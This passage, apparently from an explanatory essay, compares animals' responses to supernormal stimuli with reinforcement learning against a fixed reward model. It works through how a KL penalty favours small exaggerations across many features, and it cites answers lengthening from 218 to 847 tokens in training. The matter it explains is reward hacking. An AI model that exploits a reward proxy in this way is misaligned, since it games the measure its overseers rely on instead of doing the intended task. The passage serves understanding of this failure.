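| What searches for extremes | Experimenters with dummies, and the evolution of signals and brood parasites | Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning |
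| What limits the search | What a body can grow or an egg can be, and competing responses such as fear | The KL penalty, early stopping, the number of samples and any ceiling on the reward |
| How errors are corrected | Selection against costly mistakes, and learning | New comparisons, retraining and audits |

The analogy is weakest in the third row. A herring gull encounters a giant green egg only if someone makes one, whereas each reinforcement-learning run in Wang and colleagues' main experiment generated about 300,000 answers, and training used all of them to raise the score. Cuckoos and other species do exploit animals' responses, but their hosts can evolve in response, while a reward model usually stays fixed until someone retrains it.

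A physical limit stops one feature from growing, whereas a KL penalty depends on the total change in the answers. Suppose a score gives equal weight to 16 independent, normally distributed features. Moving the average of one feature by s standard deviations adds s²/2 nats to the KL divergence. A total of 8 nats is enough to raise a single feature by 4 standard deviations, which adds 4 points to the score, or to raise all 16 by one standard deviation each, which adds 16. The penalty therefore favours small exaggerations in many features, which probably matter little for animals that respond to only a few. Real training can still greatly exaggerate a single feature. In one pairing in Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers lengthened from 218 to 847 tokens.
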